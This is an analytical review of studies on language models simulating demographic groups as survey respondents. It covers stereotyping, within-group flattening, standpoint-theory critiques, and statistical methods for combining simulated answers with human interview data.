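The members answered as themselves, while the outsiders and the models answered as someone else. A person asked to answer as a blind person will probably mention blindness to show that they are following the instruction. The models might therefore resemble outsiders because they had the same task, not because they learned from outsiders' texts. Researchers could test this by asking blind people to write an answer that sounds typical of a blind person. If the models still resembled the outsiders more than the blind participants, the shared task would be a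 much less plausible explanation.

Some participants also seem to have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read a sample of the answers and judged that 8 of 100 men imitating women had used one, but none of the 100 women. For non-binary identity, the researcher identified 6 outsiders and 2 members. A single chatbot-written imitation could be the closest match for many of a model's answers, which would make the model look more like outsiders than it is. This probably doesn't explain the main results, because the models' answers about what life is like for women were not consistently closer to those of outsiders, even though the imbalance in chatbot use was largest there.

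The measures also have limits. A model's answers can be closer to outsiders' than to members' while being far from both. For many groups, members and outsiders didn't differ significantly, so it matters less which of them a model resembles. Where answers were sorted into categories, human participants classified their own but GPT-3.5 classified the models', so some of the differences may come from the classifier.

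The experiment is good evidence that the models of 2023 sounded more like outsiders on some questions and for some groups, but weaker evidence about why. The participants were also all in the United States and used a paid survey website, and current leading models are far more capable than GPT-4 was.

### Do newer models stereotype less?

Most studies of newer models have not included outsiders' imitations of group members, so they can show that a portrayal is stereotyped but not whose stereotype it is.

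In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) had 126 Americans answer six questions about themselves, such as what an average day is like. They then gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 the same questions and these people's demographics. They compared the answers by looking for marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in a reference group's. With white people as the reference group, the marked words for simulated Hispanic people included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "heritage". Those for real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science" and "hope".

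Race stayed prominent in the simulated descriptions even when the prompt also gave the person's age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This weakens the objection that a prompt giving only race cues the model to write about race, a cue the human participants didn't have. The simulated descriptions were also flattering, so a developer who checks only for insults would miss this kind of stereotype. On a scale from −1 to 1, software rated the sentiment of the Hispanic ones at 0.81, compared with 0.48 for those by real people.

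In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested how five open-weight models simulated 15 groups. Self-descriptions by simulated non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people tended to contain the most marked words. Every prompt was in English, but up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic people were not, compared with at most 0.8 percent for other groups. The researchers treated any difference between groups' self-descriptions as a warning sign and had no self-descriptions by real people to compare them with. Treating a difference as a warning sign is reasonable when a model answers an English question in Spanish, but less so when a simulated non-binary person uses the word "gender" to describe themselves.

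Larger models did not do better. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B produced some of the most stereotyped text, and the smallest model, OLMo 2 7B, did best. There is some evidence of stereotyping in leading commercial models too. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models link Straattaal, a Dutch street language, with the names of people from migrant families. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some of the strongest associations. The associations became stronger when the prompt named the ethnic groups, and for the larger models they came close to the maximum score. Giskard's *StereoTales* found more than 1,500 stereotyped associations in over 650,000 stories by 23 leading models, and many appeared in every model. Neither study asked models to stand in for survey participants, but they make it unlikely that the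 problem has disappeared in newer models.

*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, which Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared how 193 people and five open-weight models rated 50 groups defined by combinations of characteristics such as race, gender and sexuality. The people were rating groups other than their own. The study therefore tests whether a model can reproduce the stereotypes people hold, and one might expect a model trained on outsiders' texts to do this well.

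The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. On average, the models' ratings differed from people's by 1.5 to 2 times a baseline for variation within the human ratings. The models' accuracy also differed between subgroups. For disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, every model had a ratio comparing accuracy between subgroups that fell below four fifths, a common threshold for unfairness.

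So some models may be more negative about a group than outsiders are. But people may hide negative opinions from researchers, in which case the models could be closer to what the raters really thought. The negative ratings are also compatible with the flattering self-descriptions that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found, because a model can rate a group poorly and still write warmly when it plays one of the group's members, particularly if post-training has taught it to be polite.

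### Are some groups flattened more than others?

In Wang and colleagues' study, all four models gave less varied answers than real participants did, for nearly every group and on nearly all measures. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five answer categories across 100 answers. When the models played non-binary people, they often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they". One real participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

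This flattening affected white men as well as Black women. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested whether models flatten minorities more. ChatGPT wrote 52,000 very short texts, including biographies, funny stories and horror stories, about men and women of four ethnic groups. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than texts about men by only 0.04. The ethnic differences arose partly because ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the character belonged to a minority, but they remained when the researchers compared texts on similar subjects.

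Psychologists have found that people, too, tend to see members of groups they don't belong to as more alike. People in groups with less power sometimes see their own group that way, so a model's more uniform portrayal of a group could come from texts by members as well as by outsiders.

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the models' texts with real people's writing. The table shows how varied the self-descriptions were within each group when the models were given only the person's race. Higher numbers mean more variety.

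| Group | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.92 | 1.68 |
| Black | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Hispanic | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| Asian | 1.86 | 1.11 |
| American Indian | 1.91 | 1.10 |

Real people's descriptions were about equally varied in every group. The models' descriptions were less varied than real people's, by 12 percent for white people and 42 percent for American Indians. Each group had only 21 to 28 people, but the gaps are large. Adding the rest of each person's profile to the prompt raised the models' overall variety from 1.62 to 1.71, about a third of the way to real people's 1.91.

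These studies all measured similarity with embeddings, which come from language models that may themselves be biased. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4 without embeddings and found that the bias was not robust. The size of the gender difference also varies a lot. It was tiny in the ChatGPT texts, but *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4* (Lee, 2025) found a difference of at least 0.26 standard deviations when GPT-4o mini wrote stories about pictures of faces. So it is safer to conclude that models flatten everyone than that they always flatten a particular minority more.

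Studies disagree about which groups' opinions models simulate least accurately. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review, warns that simulations may be less accurate and less varied for disadvantaged groups. But Lutz and colleagues compared models' and real Americans' answers to 100 Pew questions and found the closest match for Black people and the worst for white people. Pew's own test, by contrast, found especially large errors for Black adults.

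### How flattening and exaggeration go together

When a model overuses a trait it associates with a group, it can make people within the group too similar and also make the groups too different. Suppose that 30 percent of blind people and 5 percent of sighted people mention accessibility when asked about their bank. A model that has learned to associate blindness with accessibility might mention it in 95 percent of its answers as a blind person and in none as a sighted person. The difference between the groups would grow from 25 percentage points to 95, and nearly all the simulated blind people would mention the same thing.

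Flattening can also hide a difference between groups. If 70 percent of one group and 55 percent of another support a policy, a model that always gives each group's majority answer will show unanimous support in both, and the 15-point gap disappears. The same model would exaggerate the gap if the two majorities were on opposite sides. A researcher therefore can't predict from flattening alone whether a simulation will exaggerate or hide a given difference.

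Some measures can't distinguish a larger gap between groups from a smaller spread within them. One is eta-squared, the share of total variation that lies between groups, which Chen and colleagues reported. Suppose two equally large groups average 3.0 and 3.4 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. The variance between the groups is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance within them is 1, so eta-squared is 0.04 / 1.04, or about 4 percent. If a simulation reproduces both averages but shrinks the standard deviation within each group to 0.4, eta-squared rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 20 percent. Group membership then looks about five times as important, although the gap between the averages has not changed.

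Two findings that models exaggerate the differences between groups may partly reflect flattening, meaning too little variety within each group. Wang and colleagues report that the models' answers differed between identities even more than outsiders' imitations did. One of their tests compared distances between groups with distances within them, so flattening alone would make the groups look further apart. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues take high "novelty" scores as evidence that models make racial groups too different, but they calculate novelty from the variety within each group, so the scores partly measure flattening. Their lists of marked words are better evidence of exaggeration. To measure exaggeration directly, researchers should compare the gap between two groups' average answers in the simulation with the same gap among people.

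### Do names or higher temperatures help?

Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's. Even at 1.4, where the model wrote nonsense, its answers matched people's on only one of four measures of variety, the share of unusual words.

Changing the temperature doesn't reliably make stories about different groups equally varied either. In Lee's test of GPT-4o mini, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about white people at every temperature from 0 to 1.5, but less alike at 2. Stories about women were more alike than stories about men at every setting. In *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, Lee and Jeon (2025) found racial differences in five of six models, and little sign that they came from the models being more certain of the next word for some groups. This suggests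 that the differences arise before the random draw that temperature controls.

Wang and colleagues found that using names instead of labels improved simulations of Black people, with exceptions such as Black men simulated by Llama 2. Names made less difference to simulations of white people. Lutz and colleagues also found fewer marked words when they used a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", instead of a label.

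Answers can sound less stereotyped without being more accurate. The model that matched the Pew answers best had an average error of 0.14 with both names and ordinary labels, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The error fell to 0.12 when the prompt was an interview in which the person stated their own race and gender. This modest improvement is what one would expect if first-person statements lead a model to draw more on texts written by members of the group.

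Names can also mislead. Some surnames that are common among Black Americans led the models to describe people living in France, including a Mr. Jeanbaptiste from Paris. Names are also little use for indicating that someone is non-binary, and non-binary people were among the groups misportrayed most consistently by the models Wang and colleagues tested. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) used unisex names for them, while acknowledging that many non-binary people don't have unisex names and that many men and women do.

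Sometimes developers add demographic labels only to get a wider range of answers, for example when looking for possible harms of a new app. This risks essentialising the groups. For example, GPT-4 opened messages with "Hey sis" when playing a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when playing a white man. Wang and colleagues tested whether such labels are necessary by giving the models other characteristics instead, such as a personality type, a star sign or a few random facts, such as having a cat named George. For every model, at least one of these alternatives produced as wide a range of answers as race, gender, age or disability did. A team that only wants variety could use one of these alternatives and avoid essentialising demographic groups.

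## Would a perfect statistical match capture people's perspectives?

Suppose developers eventually correct the errors described so far, and a model reproduces every group's answers exactly, including the disagreements within each group and the links between one opinion and another. Some critics think this still wouldn't be enough. A member of one research team says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies* that human participants contribute nuances no model can provide, "no matter how good the technology is". But if a nuance affects what people answer, a perfect match includes it by definition, so the objection must concern something other than the answers.

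### The argument from standpoint theory

Imagine a bus company asks wheelchair users why they don't take the bus more often. The possible answers are the fare, the journey time, the distance to the stop and a preference for driving. Half choose the distance, and so does exactly half of a silicon sample, so the company plans more stops. None of the answers covers the main problem, which is that drivers who are running late often don't stop for wheelchair users, because lowering the ramp takes time. Some wheelchair users have begun to work this out by comparing their experiences.

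A standpoint theorist could argue as follows:

1. Researchers choose the questions and the possible answers in advance. A perfect match shows only that the model answers those questions as people do.
2. A simulated respondent cannot refuse or reframe a question on behalf of the people it represents.
3. Simulated respondents do not reflect together on a situation they share, and groups develop new concepts through such reflection.
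4. No accountable speaker stands behind a simulated answer.
5. Capturing a group's perspective requires that its members can challenge the questions, develop concepts together and answer for what they say.
6. Therefore, a model that matches a group's answers perfectly has not captured its perspective.

Harding and Haraway were not writing about language models, so only the general ideas come from them. The concern about questions comes from Harding, who argued that shared assumptions enter research when scientists choose their problems. In *Objectivity for Sciences from Below*, she says that a standpoint outside a discipline can provide the distance needed to assess it critically. She and other standpoint theorists also hold the achievement thesis, which links shared reflection to new concepts. Applying that thesis to a set of simulated respondents extends their view.

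The demand for accountability comes from Haraway. The idea behind the premise about refusing also comes from her, because she regards the object of knowledge as a "witty agent" with effects of its own, as *The world as witty agent* explains. Later authors turned these ideas into specific claims about simulated participants. Neither philosopher said what capturing a group's perspective would require, so the fifth premise goes beyond their work, and defenders of simulation have the most reason to dispute it.

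### Nineteen interviewers try a simulation

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 researchers in the United States to interview simulated participants. All had experience in qualitative research, which relies more on detailed accounts of people's lives than on counts of answers. Each brought a transcript from a recent study, described a participant to GPT-4 Turbo and spent 30 to 45 minutes asking the model their original questions.

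Most of the researchers were sceptical beforehand and were surprised by how much the simulated answers resembled real ones. Henri (a pseudonym) had studied care homes, and the simulated residents complained, as real ones had, that they had little say over their routines. Nadia (also a pseudonym) found the answers so similar to her own results that she began to think about the limits of her methods. She often recruits participants through social media, so, like the model, she may miss people who are rarely online.

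The researchers noticed more differences as the interviews went on. Kapania and colleagues group their objections into six limitations. The last column of the table shows what a perfect statistical match would mean for each one.

| Limitation | Example | Would a perfect match remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers lack the concrete detail of real experience | A simulated gig worker mentioned an unsafe neighbourhood but gave too little context to show for whom it was unsafe | Yes |
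| Community perspectives disappear | A simulated Black artist fell back on stock themes from Black history | Yes |
| It is unclear whose view an answer expresses | A simulated worker praised workplace software for benefits that managers believe in but workers don't necessarily experience | Mostly |
| The researcher has too much influence | A researcher can choose exactly whom to interview and rerun the prompt until the answer fits | No |
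| Participants lose consent and agency | People whose posts helped train the model never agreed to take part in the study | No |
| Qualitative research loses standing | Reviewers who already doubt such research may conclude that a model can do it faster | No |

A perfect statistical match would resolve most of the complaints about what the model said. The complaints about how researchers treat participants and the threat to the profession would remain, though that threat is no reason to think simulated answers are wrong.

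The researchers knew they were interviewing a model, and they had a professional interest in the value of interviews. The model is also old now. Their reactions show what can go wrong, but not what would still be wrong with a much better model. Sounding authentic is also a poor test. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants*, people judged GPT-3's accounts of experiencing video games as art to be more humanlike than human-written ones.

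A deeper difficulty is that there is no single set of answers for a model to match, because what people say depends partly on who is asking and how much they trust that person. In Henri's research, occupational therapists told his team in the first interview that they try not to separate people with dementia from other residents. On the fourth day, they admitted that they do so during many activities. A model could match either answer perfectly. Researchers could specify the interviewer and the day in the prompt and have the model match the answers given in each situation, but a researcher who had met the therapists only once would have no reason to ask for the answers they gave on the fourth day.

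### What correct answers leave out

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants (13 papers and 3 commercial products). Fourteen proposals mentioned speed, eight mentioned lower costs, eight mentioned more diverse data, and six mentioned protecting participants from harm. They separate practical obstacles, such as false or outdated answers, from conflicts with the values behind research on people. Better models may overcome the practical obstacles, but Agnew and colleagues consider the conflicts intrinsic.

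One of the values, representation, means understanding people's interests and responding to them. Another, inclusion, means giving people power over the process, for instance to withhold their data, opt out or object. These definitions draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 work on public planning rather than standpoint theory, but they make the premise about refusing more precise. Wheelchair users who boycott the bus company's survey deprive the company of data and perhaps harm its reputation, but if 12 percent of simulated wheelchair users refuse to answer, the company can record that figure and run the survey again without them.

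"Intrinsic" may be too strong a word for this conflict. The company could simulate answers and still give a panel of wheelchair users the power to change the questions and reject the results. Agnew and colleagues suggest that participants could help set a project's agenda and then monitor whether the simulated substitutes reflect their concerns. Their objection is therefore to simulation that leaves people out, though some commercial products do offer to replace participants.

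The third value is understanding, which they think depends on researchers being able to imagine themselves in a participant's place. They describe an alien that appears in a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, entering a 2 on a seven-point scale of preference between two website designs. The researcher has no grounds for recording this as a preference. The example is less convincing when applied to a model that has matched thousands of people's preferences. A barometer has no experience of the weather either, but a long record of correct readings makes it informative.

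Explaining people's answers is harder than predicting them. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, describes six fallacies in the idea of replacing participants. In the later version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, they are:

- equating the prediction of tokens with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
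- taking a match with human data as an explanation of human behaviour
- attributing human qualities to AI systems
- essentialising identities
- substituting a model's data for evidence from people.

Some of these mistakes would do little harm if the match were perfect. A pollster who wrongly believed that the model had feelings would still get the right percentages. But it would still be a mistake to treat the match as an explanation. Lin distinguishes functional equivalence, in which two systems produce the same outputs, from mechanistic equivalence, in which they produce them in the same way. A digital clock and a mechanical one both tell the time, but taking one apart won't reveal how the other works. So a psychologist studying how people form opinions can't study the model's calculations instead, though this doesn't matter to a bus company that wants only the percentages.

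Substituting a model's data for evidence from people would also remain risky, because attitudes change and a past match doesn't guarantee a current one. Agnew and colleagues point out that a model trained before 2018 would not predict how social media users' worries about privacy changed after the Cambridge Analytica scandal in March 2018. Anyone relying on a perfect match would have to keep collecting data from people to check that it still held.

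### Does a survey need more than the distribution?

The simplest defence of simulation is that a survey report contains nothing except calculations from a distribution of answers. Percentages, averages, gaps between groups and correlations are all calculations of this kind. If *P* is the distribution of people's answers, *Q* is the distribution of the model's answers and *f* is any such calculation, then

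*f*(*P*) = *f*(*Q*) whenever *P* = *Q*.

The bus company would therefore reach the same decision with either set of answers, including the same mistake about bus stops, but the simulated answers would cost less and take up no one's time. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a simulated respondent has a perspective, and a critic who dislikes the four options should criticise the questionnaire.

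The defence also has a moral side. Interviews about abuse or discrimination can make people relive those experiences, and some researchers in the study by Kapania and colleagues thought a simulation might spare participants this. Others worried that simulating such experiences would make real ones less visible. Nadia could see a use for simulating members of hate groups, whom she would not feel safe interviewing.

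A perfect model might even help the company discover its mistake. The company could ask the simulated respondents an open question, such as "What stops you taking the bus?" If many real wheelchair users would mention the drivers, the simulated ones would too. A researcher could also try hundreds of questions, because each would cost almost nothing.

This is a good reply to the premise about fixed questions, because it shows that the questionnaire is at fault. But it requires a far better model, one that can match the answers people would give to any question in their own words. Someone also has to think to ask the right question and recognise an important answer. If the advantage thesis is right, wheelchair users are better placed to do both. A manager who has never waited at a stop in a wheelchair could read "the driver didn't see me" in fifty simulated answers, miss its importance and order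 brighter lighting.

### A view from everywhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes the more ambitious suggestion that a model might combine the perspectives of many groups without being confined to any of them. Neuman is interested in advice about justice rather than surveys, and starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to imagine choosing the rules of a society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics reply that people can't forget who they are, and that someone told to ignore race may also ignore the effects of racism.

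Rawls tried to reach impartiality by setting identities aside. A language model has no class, childhood or financial stake in its answer to set aside, but its training text describes a vast range of human lives, so it might approach impartiality by combining many identities. Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

Neuman has serious doubts about this himself. He accepts that the training text is not a democratic sample of human experience. A model's apparent impartiality might only be the professional language of lawyers, academics and journalists, or behavior that post-training rewarded. A model playing a poor woman does not risk eviction. Simulated people also have no political standing, so a government that asked a model what a community thinks would not have consulted the community, a substitution he calls "technocratic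 ventriloquism".

He proposes ways to find out what a model's impartiality consists of. Researchers could describe three invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, by their incomes, health and exposure to risk, and ask the model to choose a policy. They could then repeat the test with familiar labels, such as Black and white, and see whether the choice changes. The draft reports no results from these tests.

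Even a model that perfectly represented everyone's situation would need a rule for combining those situations. Suppose one policy would give 90 percent of people a welfare of 10 and the rest 2, while a second would give the same groups 8 and 6. Average welfare is 9.2 under the first policy and 7.8 under the second. Someone who wants the highest average will choose the first, and someone who follows Rawls in giving priority to the worst off will choose the second. Neuman recognises this problem and concludes that no way of weighting the voices in a model is neutral. This is close to Haraway's objection to summing partial views, because whoever chooses the weights also has a position.

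In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) respond directly to Neuman, arguing that when people treat a model as if it were speaking, its answers come from somewhere in particular. Its developers selected and filtered the text, raters decided which answers were good, a company wrote down how it should behave, and another company may have added instructions. The user's messages then shape the answer further. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the supposed view from everywhere as a "somewhere that has forgotten its address". Kapania and colleagues similarly compare simulated participants to Haraway's god trick, because readers can't tell where the knowledge comes from.

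Murray-Rust and colleagues want people to ask about a model's positionality, meaning the position someone speaks from, which the speaker can state and others can contest. They think this is more useful than asking whether a model is biased, because "biased" implies a neutral standard. They also consider the objection that marginalised people developed the concept to explain why others didn't believe them, and that it may not be right to apply it to corporate machinery. They answer that it also helps explain the opposite problem, in which people believe a machine more than they should.

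How much it matters to know about a model's filters, raters and company instructions depends on what the model is for. If a silicon sample matched every group's answers, those influences would have left no errors in it, so knowing about them would matter less. But a model that produces its own verdict on justice has no group whose answers it is supposed to match. The reply to Neuman is therefore stronger against his moral adviser than against a silicon sample that matched perfectly.

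Models are not accountable speakers, as Murray-Rust and colleagues accept, but the company that publishes a simulated survey can answer for it, and so can the model's developers. Developers can also give a community more control. Te Hiku Media's Māori language models, for example, use texts that the community governs under its own licence. But a simulated answer still lacks a member of the group who gave it and can explain it, correct it or stand by it.

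### Don't human surveys have the same fault?

A human survey also fixes its questions in advance and pools the answers. The respondents usually never meet, and readers of the report don't know who they are. If these features prevent a simulated survey from capturing a group's perspective, they should prevent a human survey from capturing it too. The argument would then give no reason to prefer people to a perfect simulation.

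Standpoint theorists can accept much of this. Harding criticized research on people long before anyone simulated them. The bus company's mistake would be just as bad if a thousand real wheelchair users had ticked the boxes. So the argument does show that matching a survey is different from capturing a standpoint, but partly because surveys of this kind don't capture standpoints in the first place.

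Human respondents can still do things that the distribution of ticks doesn't record. Suppose one wheelchair user in 200 would write in the margin that none of the four answers fits. In a survey of 1,000 wheelchair users, the company should expect about five such notes, with about a 99 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). A model that matches only the ticks would produce none, while one that also matches the notes would produce about five.

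But the notes would not be equally useful. If the company phones a real complainant, she might say that the number 12 bus drove past her on Tuesday morning. She witnessed a particular incident, so the company can check its records and speak to the driver. A simulated complainant could also supply a bus number and a day, but the incident may never have happened. Even a perfect simulation can show only how often this kind of thing happens.

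People can also contradict researchers' expectations when they can only choose from fixed answers. *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony* (Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos, 2026) compared 420 software developers in Silicon Valley with simulated ones from five leading models. All 25 questions in the human survey were closed. The researchers had expected most developers to refuse unethical orders, yet 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedom if their company pressed them to. Only about 30 percent of each model's simulated developers said the same. Political centrists in the human survey were the least concerned about technology's effects on society, a pattern that none of the models reproduced.

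A perfect model would have given 74 percent, so this result counts against the models tested, not the idea of a perfect match. But it weakens the claim that human surveys share every fault of simulated ones. The researchers wrote the questions and were still wrong about the answers. The simulated results would probably have convinced them, because the five models' results matched each other and what the researchers already believed.

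Many surveys of people lack these advantages. A firm that pays anonymous strangers a few pence each to tick boxes, and never reads their comments, won't phone anyone who complains. The strangers may not even have written the answers themselves. In one study reported by Scientific American, researchers estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of workers on a crowdsourcing site had used a language model to complete a task. A perfect simulation could replace a survey like that with little loss, but far more would be lost if it replaced interviews in which participants can reject the interviewer's assumptions. One researcher studied by Kapania and colleagues had assumed that apps gave ride-hailing drivers little information, until some drivers told her they had all they needed.

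### Most respondents have no standpoint either

Since a group has to achieve a standpoint, standpoint theorists can't assume that ordinary respondents have one. If the typical respondent has never discussed buses with other wheelchair users, simulating her answers doesn't remove a standpoint from the survey, because she didn't have one.

If 5 percent of wheelchair users belong to a group that has worked out what is wrong with the buses, they will make up about 5 percent of a perfectly representative survey, however large, and about 5 percent of a perfect simulation. In both cases their view will look like a minority opinion. But the percentage of people who hold a view is weak evidence of how well they have thought it through.

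The premise about shared reflection is therefore a weak reason to bring people back as respondents in an ordinary survey, but a much better reason to involve them before it. Disabled activists could write the questions and then use a perfect simulation to estimate how many people had the same problem. This would follow Harding's advice to start from marginalised lives more closely than having people answer questions written entirely by the bus company.

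Real respondents have one advantage here because they can go on to form a standpoint. The students who discovered that they had all lost jobs after rejecting a boss's advances had no shared concept for the experience when they arrived. Someone who fills in a bad questionnaire may complain about it to a friend, and the two of them may start a campaign. This is unlikely to happen after any particular online survey. But if companies and governments stopped asking people altogether, people would have fewer occasions to form a standpoint, and measuring a simulation's accuracy would not reveal that loss.

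### Could a model learn a standpoint by reading?

Harding and Toole both accept that outsiders can learn from a standpoint, and much of this learning comes from reading. A defender of simulation can fairly ask why a model trained on the same books couldn't learn from it too.

Critics often answer that models have no lived experience. Eleanor Drage, who studies AI ethics at Cambridge, told Scientific American that models are "just an aggregator of experience". Lin uses a thought experiment about Mary, who has studied everything about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Many philosophers think she learns something new when she first sees pink. Lin argues that a model lacks more than Mary does, because she has other sensations to build on.

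This may well be right about what pain or humiliation feels like, but as a general objection it would also exclude outsiders whom standpoint theory accepts. A man who has never been harassed can learn to recognise harassment in a workplace, and a model can learn to do the same from written accounts. If a form offered "personal reasons" as the only explanation for leaving a job, a current model could probably suggest adding harassment. In that sense, models can already reproduce and apply knowledge that groups gained by reflecting together.

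Language models have more difficulty with ideas that no one has written down yet. Text from before 1975 would have included many separate stories about bosses but hardly any uses of the term "sexual harassment". Perhaps a sufficiently good model trained on that text could have compared the stories and proposed the concept itself. Standpoint theory doesn't prove this impossible, and a model that perfectly predicted what people would say in a meeting could also predict a concept that emerged from it. The premise about shared reflection therefore doesn't establish a permanent limit on what simulation can reveal.

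A concept proposed by a model would still need testing on the people it describes. If an outsider learning from a group misunderstands its situation, members can correct the mistake. Someone who asks a simulation to confirm its own idea gets no such correction. Lin describes this as a closed loop, in which models trained on past data generate new data that repeat old errors.

### What a better match cannot supply

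Each of the premises about information weakens as the imagined model improves. If its output matches what people say in their own words, researchers can use it to discover that their questions are bad. If it also matches people's refusals and their conversations with each other, researchers can use it to predict objections and perhaps new concepts. Such a model would contain nearly everything a researcher could learn about a group in general, so it could reasonably be said to capture the content of the group's perspectives. The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong if "capturing a perspective" means knowing what people think and would come to think.

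The premise about fixed questions still mostly holds for existing models, because researchers measure matches on the questions they already have. A score of 100 percent on the bus company's questionnaire would not be evidence that the model could have identified the missing option, or that anyone had thought to look for it.

Consent and authority don't depend on accuracy. A perfect election forecast would not put anyone in office, because only votes can do that. Similarly, predicting that wheelchair users would accept a new timetable doesn't mean they have agreed to it. They might resent not being asked, even if they would have accepted it. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that some people may not want to take part in research, but point out that a fair process would ask them whether they do.

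A bus company with a perfect simulation could therefore estimate how many wheelchair users would choose each answer, and it might even find out about the drivers, but it could not truthfully tell wheelchair users that it had consulted them.

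## When can simulated answers be combined with human data?

A bus company doesn't have to choose between interviewing passengers and simulating them. It can interview some, simulate many more, and use the interviews to find out how far off the simulated answers are. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is the average of all the simulated answers plus a correction:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

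Here fᵢ is the simulated answer for each of the N people the company only simulates. Each of the n people it interviews has a real answer, yⱼ, and a simulated one, fⱼ. The correction is the average difference between the two.

Suppose a transport company simulates 10,000 passengers, and 62 percent of them support a new timetable. The company also interviews 500 real passengers and simulates the same 500. Support among them is 61 percent in the simulation but only 52 percent in the interviews. The simulated figure is 9 points too high, so the company subtracts 9 from 62 and gets 53 percent.

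Doing the sum in another order shows what the simulation contributes:

52 + (62 − 61) = 53

The interviews alone give an estimate of 52 percent. The simulated figure is 61 percent for the 500 people interviewed and 62 percent for all passengers, which suggests that those interviewed happen to be slightly less favourable than passengers in general. The estimate therefore goes up by one point, to 53 percent. The simulation's 9-point error cancels out because it affects both simulated figures.

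Simply adding simulated respondents to a human sample has no such safeguard. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the Public Sentiment Institute "boosted" a sample of 373 people with 114 AI agents. If the agents' answers were 9 points too high, they would raise the combined result by about 2 points (9 × 114/487). With 10,000 agents, the result would be nearly 9 points too high.

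### How many interviews does it save?

The one-point adjustment is worth making only if the passengers whom the model predicts to be more favourable really are more favourable. Researchers therefore multiply it by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

estimate = 52 + λ × (62 − 61)

At 0 the company ignores the simulation, and at 1 it uses the full adjustment. The best weight depends on how strongly people's real and simulated answers correlate. If that correlation is *r*, then with the best weight and a very large number of simulated answers, *n* interviews are as precise as

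*n* / (1 − *r*²)

interviews without a simulation. An average of 500 interviews is uncertain because people's answers vary. If the simulated answers account for a share *r*² of that variation, only the remaining 1 − *r*² still contributes to the uncertainty.

| Correlation | 500 interviews are worth | Interviews needed to match 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 521 | 480 |
| 0.4 | 595 | 420 |
| 0.6 | 781 | 320 |
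| 0.8 | 1,389 | 180 |

A correlation of 0.8 would cut fieldwork by almost two thirds. At 0.2, which is about what Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, the company would need only 20 fewer interviews out of 500, which would hardly justify asking each passenger 500 background questions.

Simulating more people can't raise the savings above these limits. When the correlation is weak, using the full adjustment can make the estimate less precise than using the human interviews alone. At a correlation of 0.2, if real and simulated answers vary equally, 500 interviews with the full adjustment would be only as precise as a little over 300 without it.

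A model that distinguishes the timetable's supporters from its opponents well could save the company hundreds of interviews, even if its estimates are 9 points too high for everyone. A model that gives every passenger the same 53 percent chance of supporting the timetable may get the population total exactly right, but it wouldn't save any interviews, because its answers don't help the company work out whether the 500 people it interviewed are unusual. Most studies of silicon samples judge success in nearly the opposite way.

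### How much have real studies saved?

Broska, Howes and van Loon use the term "mixed-subjects design" for a study that combines human and simulated participants in this way. The design lets researchers work out in advance which mix gives the most precision for their budget. They tested it on decisions in moral dilemmas. *This human study did not involve human subjects* reports that adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 by the formula above, adjusted for the number of simulated decisions.

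Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on a national study of what Americans eat and on two questions from Pew's panel, one comparing people's standard of living with their parents' and one about the Supreme Court. They simulated the answers with four fairly small language models and used 100 human answers for the correction. Before correction, the simulated averages were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true value, depending on how the researchers had prompted or trained the models. Correcting them, with weights chosen from the data, reduced the average error to between 3 and 5 percent.

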